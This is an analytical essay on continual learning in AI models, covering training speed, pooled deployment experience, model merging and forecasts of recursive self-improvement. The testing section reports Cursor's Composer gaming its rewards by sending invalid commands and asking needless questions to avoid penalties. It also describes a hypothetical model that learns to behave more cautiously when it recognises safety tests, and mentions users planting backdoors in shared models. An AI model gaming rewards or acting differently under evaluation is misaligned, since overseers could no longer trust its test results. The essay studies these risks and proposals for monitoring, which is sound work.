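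Even so, the total time could fall a lot before that happened. As an illustration, suppose the first training run takes four months and each later run takes 20% less time than the one before. The first ten runs then take

$$\frac{4\,(1 - 0.8^{10})}{1 - 0.8} \approx 18 \text{ months}$$

instead of 40. The tenth takes only about 16 days, but the first three take almost ten months between them. On these numbers, retraining wouldn't prevent an explosion, though it would make the beginning slow.

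If a better algorithm halves the computing a model needs, the company can train an equally good model in half the time or use the same time to train a better one, but it can't get the full benefit of both. A company that always chose shorter training runs would finish each round of improvement sooner but gain less from it, just as it would if it split a quarterly improvement into daily steps.

Continual learning offers another solution, because a company could keep updating the model it already has. That should work for new facts and skills. A new network design is harder to add because the old weights may not fit it, although Google researchers did add layers from their Hope design to an existing model. If most important discoveries need a new design, companies will still have to do large training runs, and daily updates will only improve models between those runs. But if most discoveries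 can be added to an existing model, the generation time could fall from months to days.

### Waiting for results

Companies also can't learn from a result before they have it. Jackson and colleagues report that users usually react within an hour when Composer suggests an edit. The team expects agents to work longer on their own, and users might then check on them only every few hours or less often. Feedback would become rarer but more informative, because people would be judging finished work. Cursor is still adapting its system to this.

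Frequent updates make it harder for a model to learn from long tasks. At one update every five hours, a task that takes a week spans about 34 versions. By the time the user gives feedback on the work, the version that started it has been replaced many times. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from an older version is harder and makes the model more likely to take some habit too far. A company could keep one version running until its tasks were finished, but the update loop would then take as long as the tasks.

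Small daily gains are also hard to detect. By a common rule of thumb, comparing two versions of a model reliably takes about

$$\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

tasks for each version, where $p$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. If the old version succeeds half the time and the new one is 20% better, 400 tasks each are enough. If the new one is 0.2% better, each version needs 4 million. Tab gets that many requests in about a quarter of an hour. A company whose agents do month-long projects would have no chance of finding out whether yesterday's update had helped.

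The same problem is worse for research on learning methods. To compare two methods, researchers have to let a model learn with each, and the difference may appear only after weeks, with both models using computing power the whole time. A company that updates its products every day could therefore still need months to choose a better way of updating them.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

Within the five-hour cycle, Cursor runs each new version of Composer through automatic benchmarks and releases it only if they show no significant decline. But Composer has learned to game its rewards in ways that don't necessarily lower its benchmark scores. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model sent an invalid command, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky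 edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second habit through monitoring and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to spot, because they complain when their work doesn't get done.

Users may not complain about changes that make a model more dangerous. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines how a model called CodeBot might change in the six months after it passes its safety tests. CodeBot learns hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It finds that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate users, so it refuses less often. It may also learn to recognise safety tests and behave more cautiously during them. Constant testing could make this worse, because the model would also learn from the tests.

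Lawmakers face a similar problem. Wilf-Townsend points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 base some of their rules on the computing power used to train a model. If a model gains abilities after release, its training compute becomes a less reliable guide to what it can do, and audits done before release go out of date. He thinks governments may be pressed to monitor models continuously, which could create privacy problems if each user had a different version. He also acknowledges that continual learning may be little more than better memory.

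Researchers have proposed several ways to assess a model that changes every day. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model can drift from the version that passed its tests, and testing it again if it drifts further. Developers could also log what each update taught the model, or build it so that learning can't change the parts responsible for safe behaviour. They could also inspect the model's internals after every update to check that the mechanisms that make it refuse dangerous requests are still there. This could be much quicker than running a full set of tests, but the tools for it don't exist yet.

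Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test a general-purpose system fully after every update if it changes often and learns separately from each user. They propose simulating long use of a system before release, pausing its learning at intervals to measure how it has changed. Developers could use these measurements to train a monitor that predicts how the system will change after release. The system would learn only as far ahead as the monitor could predict reliably, and the developer would pause or undo the learning if the predictions began to fail. This may not work if tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour.

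A single model that learns from all its users is the kind of system most likely to matter for takeoff, and it should also be easier to test because one set of tests covers everyone. Careful testing that lengthened the loop from one day to two weeks would slow a very fast takeoff only slightly, raising the doubling time in the earlier illustration from 2.1 months to 2.4 months.

The difference would look bigger to a company in a race. Over a year, ability would grow 33-fold with the two-week loop and 52-fold with the daily one, so a company that skipped the tests would end the year about 1.6 times as capable as one that ran them. Patel expects continual learning to pressure companies to release their best models earlier. Anthropic waited four months before releasing Mythos. If models learned mainly from deployment, it would have missed four months of learning from the public's use.

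## Whether learning from deployment compounds

Four extra months of public use help a company only if its model learns a lot from customers' work, and the company's lead keeps growing only if that learning brings in more work to learn from. The broadly deployed intelligence explosion depends on this loop, in which copies of a model pool what they learn across the economy and customers then give the improved model more work and harder work.

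In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel wrote that such an AI might in effect become a superintelligence quite quickly. By December, he expected learning of this kind to be the main source of improvement once AGI exists.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to him a way to combine the agents' lessons. Each agent could be quite specialised, with what Karpathy calls a "cognitive core" plus the knowledge and skills for one kind of job. After the agents had worked for a while, a "hive mind" model would learn their lessons in batches by distillation (training one model to reproduce the outputs of another).

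A loop like this doesn't have to accelerate. As an illustration, suppose that a model's error rate falls with its total experience $E$ in proportion to $E^{-a}$, and that the work it wins grows as errors fall, in proportion to the error rate to the power $-d$. Experience then accumulates at a rate

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{\,ad}$$

Experience grows exponentially if $ad = 1$ and faster than exponentially if $ad$ is larger. If $ad$ is below 1, experience keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep growth exponential, halving the error rate would have to bring in about a thousand times as much work if $a = 0.1$, or four times as much if $a = 0.5$.

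Employers probably won't respond this smoothly. If an AI accountant gets one tax return in ten wrong, somebody has to check them all, but if the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, the employer may stop checking and hand over the whole job. The loop could therefore run slowly for years, speed up as AI became that reliable in one occupation after another, and slow down again when little work was left to take over. A shortage of computing power could also stop a company from running more copies of the AI.

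### How much experience a training run can hold

The best reason to expect a sudden jump is Greenblatt's estimate that, if AI learned as efficiently as the best people, a training run of $10^{27}$ operations could give it about 3,300 human lifetimes of learning. That would be enough for a full career in each of about 3,300 occupations.

Deployment could supply that much experience quickly. If a lifetime of learning takes 30 years, 3,300 of them come to about 100,000 years, which a million agents would accumulate in about five weeks. Computing power would then be the limit. A lifetime of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations spread over 30 years is $10^{22}$ a year, so a million agents learning for a year would need

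$$10^6 \times 10^{22} = 10^{28} \text{ operations}$$

That is ten large training runs. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, a single run would reach that size in less than two years.

In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Greenblatt infers that AI near the human level must either learn less from each example than people do or use more computing per example than a brain, since otherwise it would soon surpass that level. An AI video editor that needed six months to become as good as a person could remain typical for long only if it learned inefficiently or needed a lot of computing to learn. If learning took a thousand times as much computing as it takes in a brain, the same training run would hold about three lifetimes of learning instead of 3,300.

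The comparison also assumes that the model keeps learning from extra lifetimes. It would learn far more from three thousand careers in different occupations than from three thousand nearly identical careers in one.

### What the millionth agent adds

Patel expects diminishing returns within an occupation. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, he thinks, and the next thousand would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of deployed copies. For example, if the error rate falls in proportion to the number of copies to the power $-0.1$, going from a thousand copies to a million multiplies it by

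$$\left(\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000}\right)^{-0.1} \approx 0.5$$

A thousand times as many agents would only halve the errors. But the exponent in this example is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. With an exponent of $-0.3$ the errors would fall to about an eighth, and with $-0.5$ to about a thirtieth.

Extra agents help most in jobs where rare events cause much of the harm. If a certain kind of fraud occurs in one audit in a million, a thousand agents that each do one audit have a 0.1% chance of seeing it, while a million agents have a 63% chance. New occupations also offer new things to learn, so a model that had learned nearly all it could from consulting might still learn quickly from insurance claims. Growth would then last only as long as there were new occupations to enter.

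Robots provide one of the most direct tests of pooled experience so far. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained up to 96 robots on tasks such as folding shirts and putting a phone and its accessories into a box. Robots on the same task shared one control model. People first taught it with demonstrations and corrections, after which it packed the phone correctly 79.2% of the time. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The robots learned by copying actions from successful attempts. When an attempt failed, the system searched all the robots' records for successes that had passed through a situation similar to the few seconds before the failure, and gave those more weight in training.

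With 16 robots, the success rate on phone packing rose to 86.7%, and with 96 it reached 98.3%. Both rates come from tests on two robots that hadn't contributed any experience. Each robot in training worked for the same length of time, so a larger fleet collected more data. Six times as many robots cut the failure rate from 13.3% to 1.7%, a power-law exponent of about $-1.2$. That is a far steeper decline than Patel's doubts would suggest.

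The same may not hold for office work. All the robots packed the same kind of box, a task with a limited number of ways to fail. The 1.7% failure rate is also based on only two failures in 120 trials. More experience didn't always help. After training with eight robots, the model was worse at packing phones than it had been at the start. With 16 robots, learning from randomly chosen successes instead of relevant ones lowered the success rate from its starting level to 64.2%. A company with a million agents would therefore need a good way to pick out the useful parts of their work.

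Limited human help can also reduce the benefit of adding robots. In the earlier stage, where people stepped in to correct the robots, adding more eventually stopped improving performance on two of the tasks and made it worse on a third. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots at once.

Improvement levelled off much sooner in a test with office-style tasks. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users whose agents shared a library of written skills. Every night an AI system read the day's sessions and proposed changes to the library, keeping only those that helped agents do better in a trial.

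| Success on | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and meetings | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

On the last two nights, the system accepted no changes for any of these kinds of task. Many of the useful lessons were about missing files and folders that were set up wrongly. Once the library has instructions for handling a missing file, another thousand agents running into the same problem add nothing. In a smaller test, one round of learning raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, but raised the score for working out deadlines only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

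Ma and colleagues call this a small-scale test, and results from eight users over six days are weak evidence about a million agents over a year. The weights also stayed frozen, so the early plateau may reflect the limits of written notes more than the limits of learning from experience.

### Combining what many agents learned

The robots sent records of their work to one training system, which updated one model. Cursor does much the same with people's coding sessions. Millidge's agents would be harder to combine, because each would already have changed its own weights.

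A simple way to merge models is to average their weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine subjects, including algebra, chemistry and coding. The average error in predicting text followed

$$L(k) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{k+b}$$

where $k$ is the number of specialists, $b$ is a small correction and $L_\infty$ is the level that the error approaches as $k$ grows. If $b$ is zero, going from one specialist to five brings 80% of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring. In the experiments, too, most of the gain came from the first five or six. Larger models did better with any number of specialists.

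Wang and colleagues explain that averaging cancels out the differences between specialists and keeps what their changes have in common. This is a serious drawback for pooled learning, because the best reason to have so many agents is that one of them may learn something rare. If a thousand agents count equally, averaging shrinks a change that only one of them made to a thousandth of its size, so the agent that had seen the rare fraud would contribute almost nothing.

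Averaging has other problems in large language models. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) says its benefits are less reliable there, and the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns of a "see-saw effect", in which improving one subject makes another worse. Several developers now distil their specialists into one model instead.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method close to Millidge's idea. The model's developers trained twelve specialists separately, in areas such as maths, coding, web search and following instructions. A single student model then attempted problems from all these areas. At every word of an attempt, training moved the student's probabilities for the next word towards those of the specialist in that area. The student was therefore trained on the situations that its own mistakes led to, which wouldn't happen if it copied finished answers.

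This is good enough for commercial models, but the student can still lose abilities. *Slow-Fast Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Capability Preservation* (2026) found that general abilities declined as training moved the student further from its starting point. Keeping the student close to a slowly changing average of its recent versions reduced this decline. According to *Branch and Consolidate*, the developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra use an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

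Distillation also works less well when teacher and student have had very different training. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) tested this with a small student model and specialist teachers in five areas. The student struggled to learn from the medical and tool-use specialists, which had trained on worked examples, but it recovered the abilities of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning. Agents that had spent months in different jobs might differ much more than these specialists did.

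A hive mind would also have to combine far more than twelve models. The Solar developers chose each specialist's area, so they knew which one to trust on a given problem. Their chips still couldn't hold all twelve at once, so they had to load each teacher when they needed it. With a million agents, nobody would have chosen the areas in advance, and two employers might have taught their agents opposite rules. The system would have to work out which lessons hold outside the office where they were learned. Shared written skills already have this problem. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) warns that a local fix may suit only the task that prompted it or spread new faults to other agents.

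Some users might also try to corrupt the shared model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a company would stop them from planting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. He accepts that combining many users' weights may be harder than updating one user's, but he expects companies to solve this eventually. Training one model on everyone's records would avoid the need to merge weights, as it did for the robots, but customers would have to hand over those records.

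### The cost of separate weights

A company could avoid merging altogether and give each customer a separate model, but this would be expensive. To produce the next token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use one reading for many conversations at once, which engineers call a batch. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 lecture by the head of the chip company MatX, Pope worked out how large a batch should be. (Patel, who hosted the lecture, is an investor in MatX.)

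Let $N_{\text{total}}$ be the number of weights in the model and $N_{\text{active}}$ the number it uses for each token. Reading the weights takes time in proportion to $N_{\text{total}}/M$, where $M$ is the speed of the memory. Calculating the next token for $B$ conversations takes time in proportion to $B\,N_{\text{active}}/F$, where $F$ is the speed of calculation. The chip makes full use of both when the two times are equal:

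$$B = \frac{F}{M} \times \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}} \approx 300 \times 8 = 2{,}400$$

The ratio of 300 has stayed fairly stable across recent generations of chips. The 8 is Pope's rough figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. He also said that about 37 billion of the model's 700 billion weights are active, which would put that figure nearer 19 and the efficient batch at about 5,700, so 2,400 is best read as a minimum. Pope said companies often run batches two or three times larger than this formula gives, because real systems are less efficient.

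Smaller batches waste much of the chip's computing power. In this simplified account, a customer with 240 simultaneous conversations would pay about ten times as much per token as one with 2,400. Patel estimates that serving a single user costs at least a hundred times as much, and Pope said that serving people without batches could cost up to a thousand times as much. Pope estimated that an efficient batch produces about 128,000 tokens a second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide Gemini traffic he remembered Google announcing.

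A bank with thousands of busy agents might therefore afford its own weights, but a dentist couldn't. Patel's argument applies only if learning about a customer requires changing all of the model's weights. If small add-on weights were enough, customers could share the main model and the penalty would mostly disappear.

These costs would push small customers towards the shared model, where a company could pool what it learns from them. Large customers could afford to keep their lessons private. They would also have the most experience to contribute, so the shared model could miss much of the most useful experience.

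### Who gets to keep the lessons

Patel expects AI companies to bargain for this experience. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* suggests that they may subsidize customers who let them train on their sessions, especially on difficult and valuable work. They may also withhold their best models from businesses that won't agree.

He expects businesses to be wary of models that learn on the job, because they are hard to replace. He can now start a software project with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. But once a model has spent months learning how a business works, switching suppliers would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one, so the supplier could raise its prices.

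Some businesses may train their own models instead. Flybridge's *The Continual Learning Opportunity* argues that the biggest winners will be companies whose products generate data that no competitor can reproduce. For example, the finance company Ramp trained a small model on its own spreadsheet-search data, and the model was more accurate at that task than a leading general one. Flybridge says only a handful of businesses have the chips and researchers to train models alone. It is a venture capital firm that invests in companies selling help with this, so it has an interest in the argument.

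If many businesses took this route, learning could still compound inside each of them, but no single model would learn every job. Patel expects AI systems to become more varied as they learn from different experiences, though strong pooling of what they learn would reduce that variety.

### Would the leading company pull away?

In December 2025 Patel expected no company to pull far ahead, because rivals would copy the leader's method. In August 2026 he leaned more towards a widening gap, predicting that the returns to being ahead will accelerate and that continual learning will give leading companies the lasting protection from competitors that they currently lack.

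Both predictions could be partly right. Rivals can often work out the leader's method by using its product, but they can't copy the experience it gains from a year of customers' work. How much that experience is worth depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose the leader has ten times as much experience as its rival. If errors fall with experience to the power $-0.1$, the leader makes about 21% fewer errors. With an exponent of $-0.5$, it makes about 68% fewer. Patel's doubts about the millionth consultant therefore weaken his own prediction of accelerating returns, unless customers will pay a lot for a slightly better model.

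The same calculation applies to early release. If one company has 24 months of comparable experience and its rival has 20, the first company makes less than 2% fewer errors with an exponent of $-0.1$, and about 9% fewer with $-0.5$. A four-month lead would matter more early on, when it might double a company's experience, or if each new model had to learn mostly from its own work. The benefit could still be enough to make companies hurry. Patel concludes that governments should inspect AI companies every month or quarter instead of focusing on tests before release.

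So far, there is little sign that usage data gives any AI company a lasting lead. Patel wrote in December 2025 that the top three companies were changing places every month or so, despite the advantage that feedback from chat users was supposed to bring. He suspects that rumours, reverse engineering and staff moving between companies spread ideas too quickly for any company to stay ahead. Cursor's modest gains from its customers' reactions don't show a lasting advantage over competitors. Ramp's model beat a larger one only at a narrow task.

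None of these cases fully tests the loop that Patel describes. A chat user's rating mostly records whether they liked an answer, while an agent that stays in a job for six months can get feedback on whether its work succeeded. A better test would compare two companies that started with similar models but had very different numbers of agents at work. If the model with more agents also improved faster at jobs it had never done, it would be learning more from deployment than how to serve its existing customers.

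## What surveys and published forecasts show about the disagreement

No company has published such a comparison, so forecasters have to guess how much learning on the job matters. Few have made numerical estimates about continual learning itself. The best-known forecasts are about AGI or automated research, and continual learning affects them only indirectly, if at all.

### Questions about continual learning itself

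Subramani and Arike surveyed AI safety researchers while writing their 2026 series. Ten people replied, including staff at METR and Redwood Research and two PhD students. One respondent asked to have their answers left out, and every question was optional, so each result below comes from six or seven people.

- *Wide use within three years.* Seven people gave a probability that continually learning agents would be widespread by then. Five put it below 50%, and three of those put it below 30%.
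- *The first transformative AI.* Six people gave a probability that it would be a continually learning agent. Four put it above 50%, and three of those put it above 70%. Subramani and Arike defined transformative AI as AI that can do, without human help, the tasks behind most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.

The answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. Subramani and Arike call the survey fairly low-effort and say a better one would have a more systematic method, more respondents and more established experts. They chose whom to ask, and even if they had picked the seven people at random, a result of five out of seven would be compatible with about 36% to 92% of the field holding that view. The survey is therefore better evidence that safety researchers disagree than of what most of them think.

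Respondents' written comments help explain why their forecasts differed. One gave a 40% chance that agents would be widespread, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected continual learning to take 10 to 15 years. A third thought the definition was too loose to support a forecast.

The two results don't show that most respondents think transformative AI is more than three years away. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that learning agents will be widespread within three years and a 70% chance that the first transformative AI will be a learning agent. If transformative learning agents would spread quickly, that person could still give transformative AI up to a 60% chance of arriving within three years, made up of 30% for AI that learns continually and 30% for AI that doesn't. The chance could be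 higher if a company kept the first learning agents to itself.

A small play-money prediction market, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?*, stood at 40% in late October 2025. To count, a breakthrough must make general language models better at learning from context, and it must come from a major new idea rather than more scaling. A paper claiming a good result isn't enough.

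These rules make the price hard to interpret. Lambert could reasonably bet against a breakthrough of this kind because he expects scaling to produce something like continual learning, but so could someone who thinks the problem is ten years from a solution. The market could settle as "yes" if a model handled long contexts unusually well, even if its weights never changed. It could also settle as "no" when Douglas believed his prediction for 2026 had come true.

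### A measurement that moved the forecasts

The biggest recent change in published forecasts came from evidence about the speed of AI research. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic before publishing their report on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident.

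Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He added that METR doesn't think AI can yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

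Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They now forecast two milestones, both on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much:

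- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The range covers the forecasters' different views.

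Lifland's median for the first milestone had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They used several methods that gave fairly similar dates.

| How the forecasters estimated it | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
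| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

None of these methods includes continual learning as a separate variable. Recent trends already reflect any slowdown from AI's poor learning on the job, but that slowdown could get worse. Someone who shares Patel's view would doubt the first row most, because research taste is the skill that might take years of experience to develop.

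A Superhuman AI Researcher needs to be good only at AI research, while an AI that dominates top experts needs to match what lawyers, managers and video editors learn over years of work. If continual learning is as large an obstacle as Patel thinks, there should be a long delay between the two milestones. Lifland and his colleagues don't expect one, so they must think automated researchers will either solve continual learning quickly or find a way around it.

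The group's last detailed forecasts for the automated coder came in August. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 had changed little by then. The AI Futures Project explains the reasoning with a simple extrapolation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one would double every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

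$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and gives a date of about May 2028. Brendan Halstead, one of the other forecasters, put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The November forecast implies earlier dates, since an AI that could replace a company's researchers should also be able to replace its programmers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their forecast dates had long differed. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that their forecasts for the later milestone hadn't moved closer together, even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away, and asked what would settle the disagreement. Three months later, both expected the earlier milestone in 2027. They had changed their forecasts because of evidence about the speed of research rather than news about continual learning.

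### How strong the case for 2027 is

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thinks the finding is a bigger deal than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she points out that progress comes from both computing power and better algorithms. If only algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, so in a simple model where the two count equally, research labour has to become

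$$2^2 \text{ to } 3^2 = 4 \text{ to } 9$$

times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now around 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

This argument doesn't require AI to learn on the job, which supports the view that automated research can come before continual learning. But outsiders can't rule out that continual learning contributed, because METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted. One reason could be that Anthropic frequently updates models on its own researchers' work.

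Mowshowitz is more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Ramez Naam doubts that the benchmarks reflect real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he reports that, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

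Part of Naam's gap may reflect what people learn on the job. METR times its tasks with generally skilled people, while an expert who already knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. An AI without that familiarity is closer to the newcomer's position. If familiarity accounted for the full factor of ten, a factor of about three or four would remain for vague instructions, messy projects and other problems. Naam's data don't separate these causes, so ten is an upper limit on what experience alone could explain.

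### What a different date is worth

A forecaster's date for continual learning affects a forecast of recursive self-improvement only through what they expect to happen with and without it. Let $c$ be the probability that continual learning arrives by 2028. Let $a$ be the probability of recursive self-improvement by 2030 if it does, and $b$ the probability if it doesn't. The overall probability is

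$$P = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

The numbers below are invented. One forecaster gives continual learning a 70% chance of arriving by 2028, and the other gives it 30%.

| Chance of self-improvement by 2030 | Forecaster at 70% | Forecaster at 30% | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% with continual learning, 20% without | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| 60% with, 5% without | 43.5% | 21.5% | 22 points |
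| 50% with, 45% without | 48.5% | 46.5% | 2 points |

The two forecasts differ by $a - b$ times the gap between their values of $c$. In the last row, two people who strongly disagree about continual learning make almost the same forecast, because neither thinks it matters much.

People can also agree about the date and still make very different forecasts. Suppose two people both give continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the same date. If one gives self-improvement a 50% chance with continual learning and 45% without it, their overall forecast is 47.5%. If the other gives 40% and 5%, their overall forecast is 22.5%. This 25-point gap is larger than in any row of the table, where people disagreed only about dates. Much of the dispute is therefore about the conditional probabilities, $a$ and $b$. A survey that asked for both, with a clear definition of continual learning, would be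 more useful than another survey of dates.

### A sign or a cause

We can't tell even from $a$ and $b$ whether continual learning causes recursive self-improvement. Kokotajlo could expect the two to arrive together because automated research produces both.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI automates most AI research by 2028. If it does, continual learning has a 90% chance of arriving by then, and recursive self-improvement has an 80% chance by 2030. If it doesn't, their chances are 20% and 10%. These numbers are also invented, and continual learning has no effect on self-improvement in this example. Even so,

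$$P(\text{self-improvement} \mid \text{continual learning}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 67\%$$

and the probability without continual learning is about 18%. The overall probability is 45%. Someone who knew nothing else and heard that continual learning had arrived should therefore raise their forecast from 45% to 67%, because the news makes it more likely that AI has automated research.

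If continual learning were only a sign that self-improvement was coming, a successful ban on it would leave the chance of self-improvement at 45%, because automated research would go ahead without it. If continual learning caused the whole difference, a ban would lower the chance to 18%. Amodei suggested leaving continual learning out of AI systems to make them easier to keep aligned, so a treaty could be worthwhile even if it didn't slow takeoff. But it would probably not delay takeoff much unless continual learning is a cause.

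Continual learning is also less useful as a sign that AI has automated research when forecasters can observe that automation directly. In the example, a forecaster who already knows that AI has automated research should give self-improvement a probability of 80% whether or not continual learning has arrived. METR's measurement provides some direct evidence of automation, so news about continual learning should now change Kokotajlo's forecast less than it would have in 2025.

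Kokotajlo would treat the arrival of continual learning mainly as a sign that research had sped up, but also as a reason to expect further progress. In *AI 2027*, automated research finds better ways to learn, and those then help produce the next model.

### What an announcement should change

Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, so a company's use of the term shouldn't persuade anyone by itself. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has a system that learns as people do at work. The company would announce it 90% of the time if it had one, and would use the same words 45% of the time if it had only a better memory feature. After an announcement, the probability is

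$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.45} \approx 33\%$$

The forecaster should become somewhat more confident, but would learn much more from seeing what the system can do.

Someone who agrees with Patel should look for an AI that keeps getting better at an unfamiliar job for months without people building practice tasks for it. Such an AI would be a reason to forecast office automation several years earlier and, if its copies could also pool what they learned, to expect a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. A coding assistant that remembered its instructions better would be a poor reason to change either forecast.

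For Kokotajlo, it matters how the company made the discovery. If AI agents did in two months what researchers had expected to take years, research has sped up a great deal. If people found the method through ordinary work, the announcement would be little evidence about research speed, though the method could still shorten the time between automated researchers and AI that beats experts at everything. If AI has taken over research by the end of 2027 but still learns poorly on the job two years later, he would have been right about automated research but wrong that it quickly brings continual learning.

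Someone who thinks notes and long contexts are enough for continual learning should barely change their view when those tools improve. They should reconsider if training a model's weights on its daily work produced large gains at jobs where good notes had stopped helping. Nesov's reaction to such gains should depend on whether the system had set its own practice tasks.

Even a very successful language-model product might not change Byrnes's forecast much. He would have more reason for alarm if a small laboratory showed an unimpressive prototype that learned the way a brain does.
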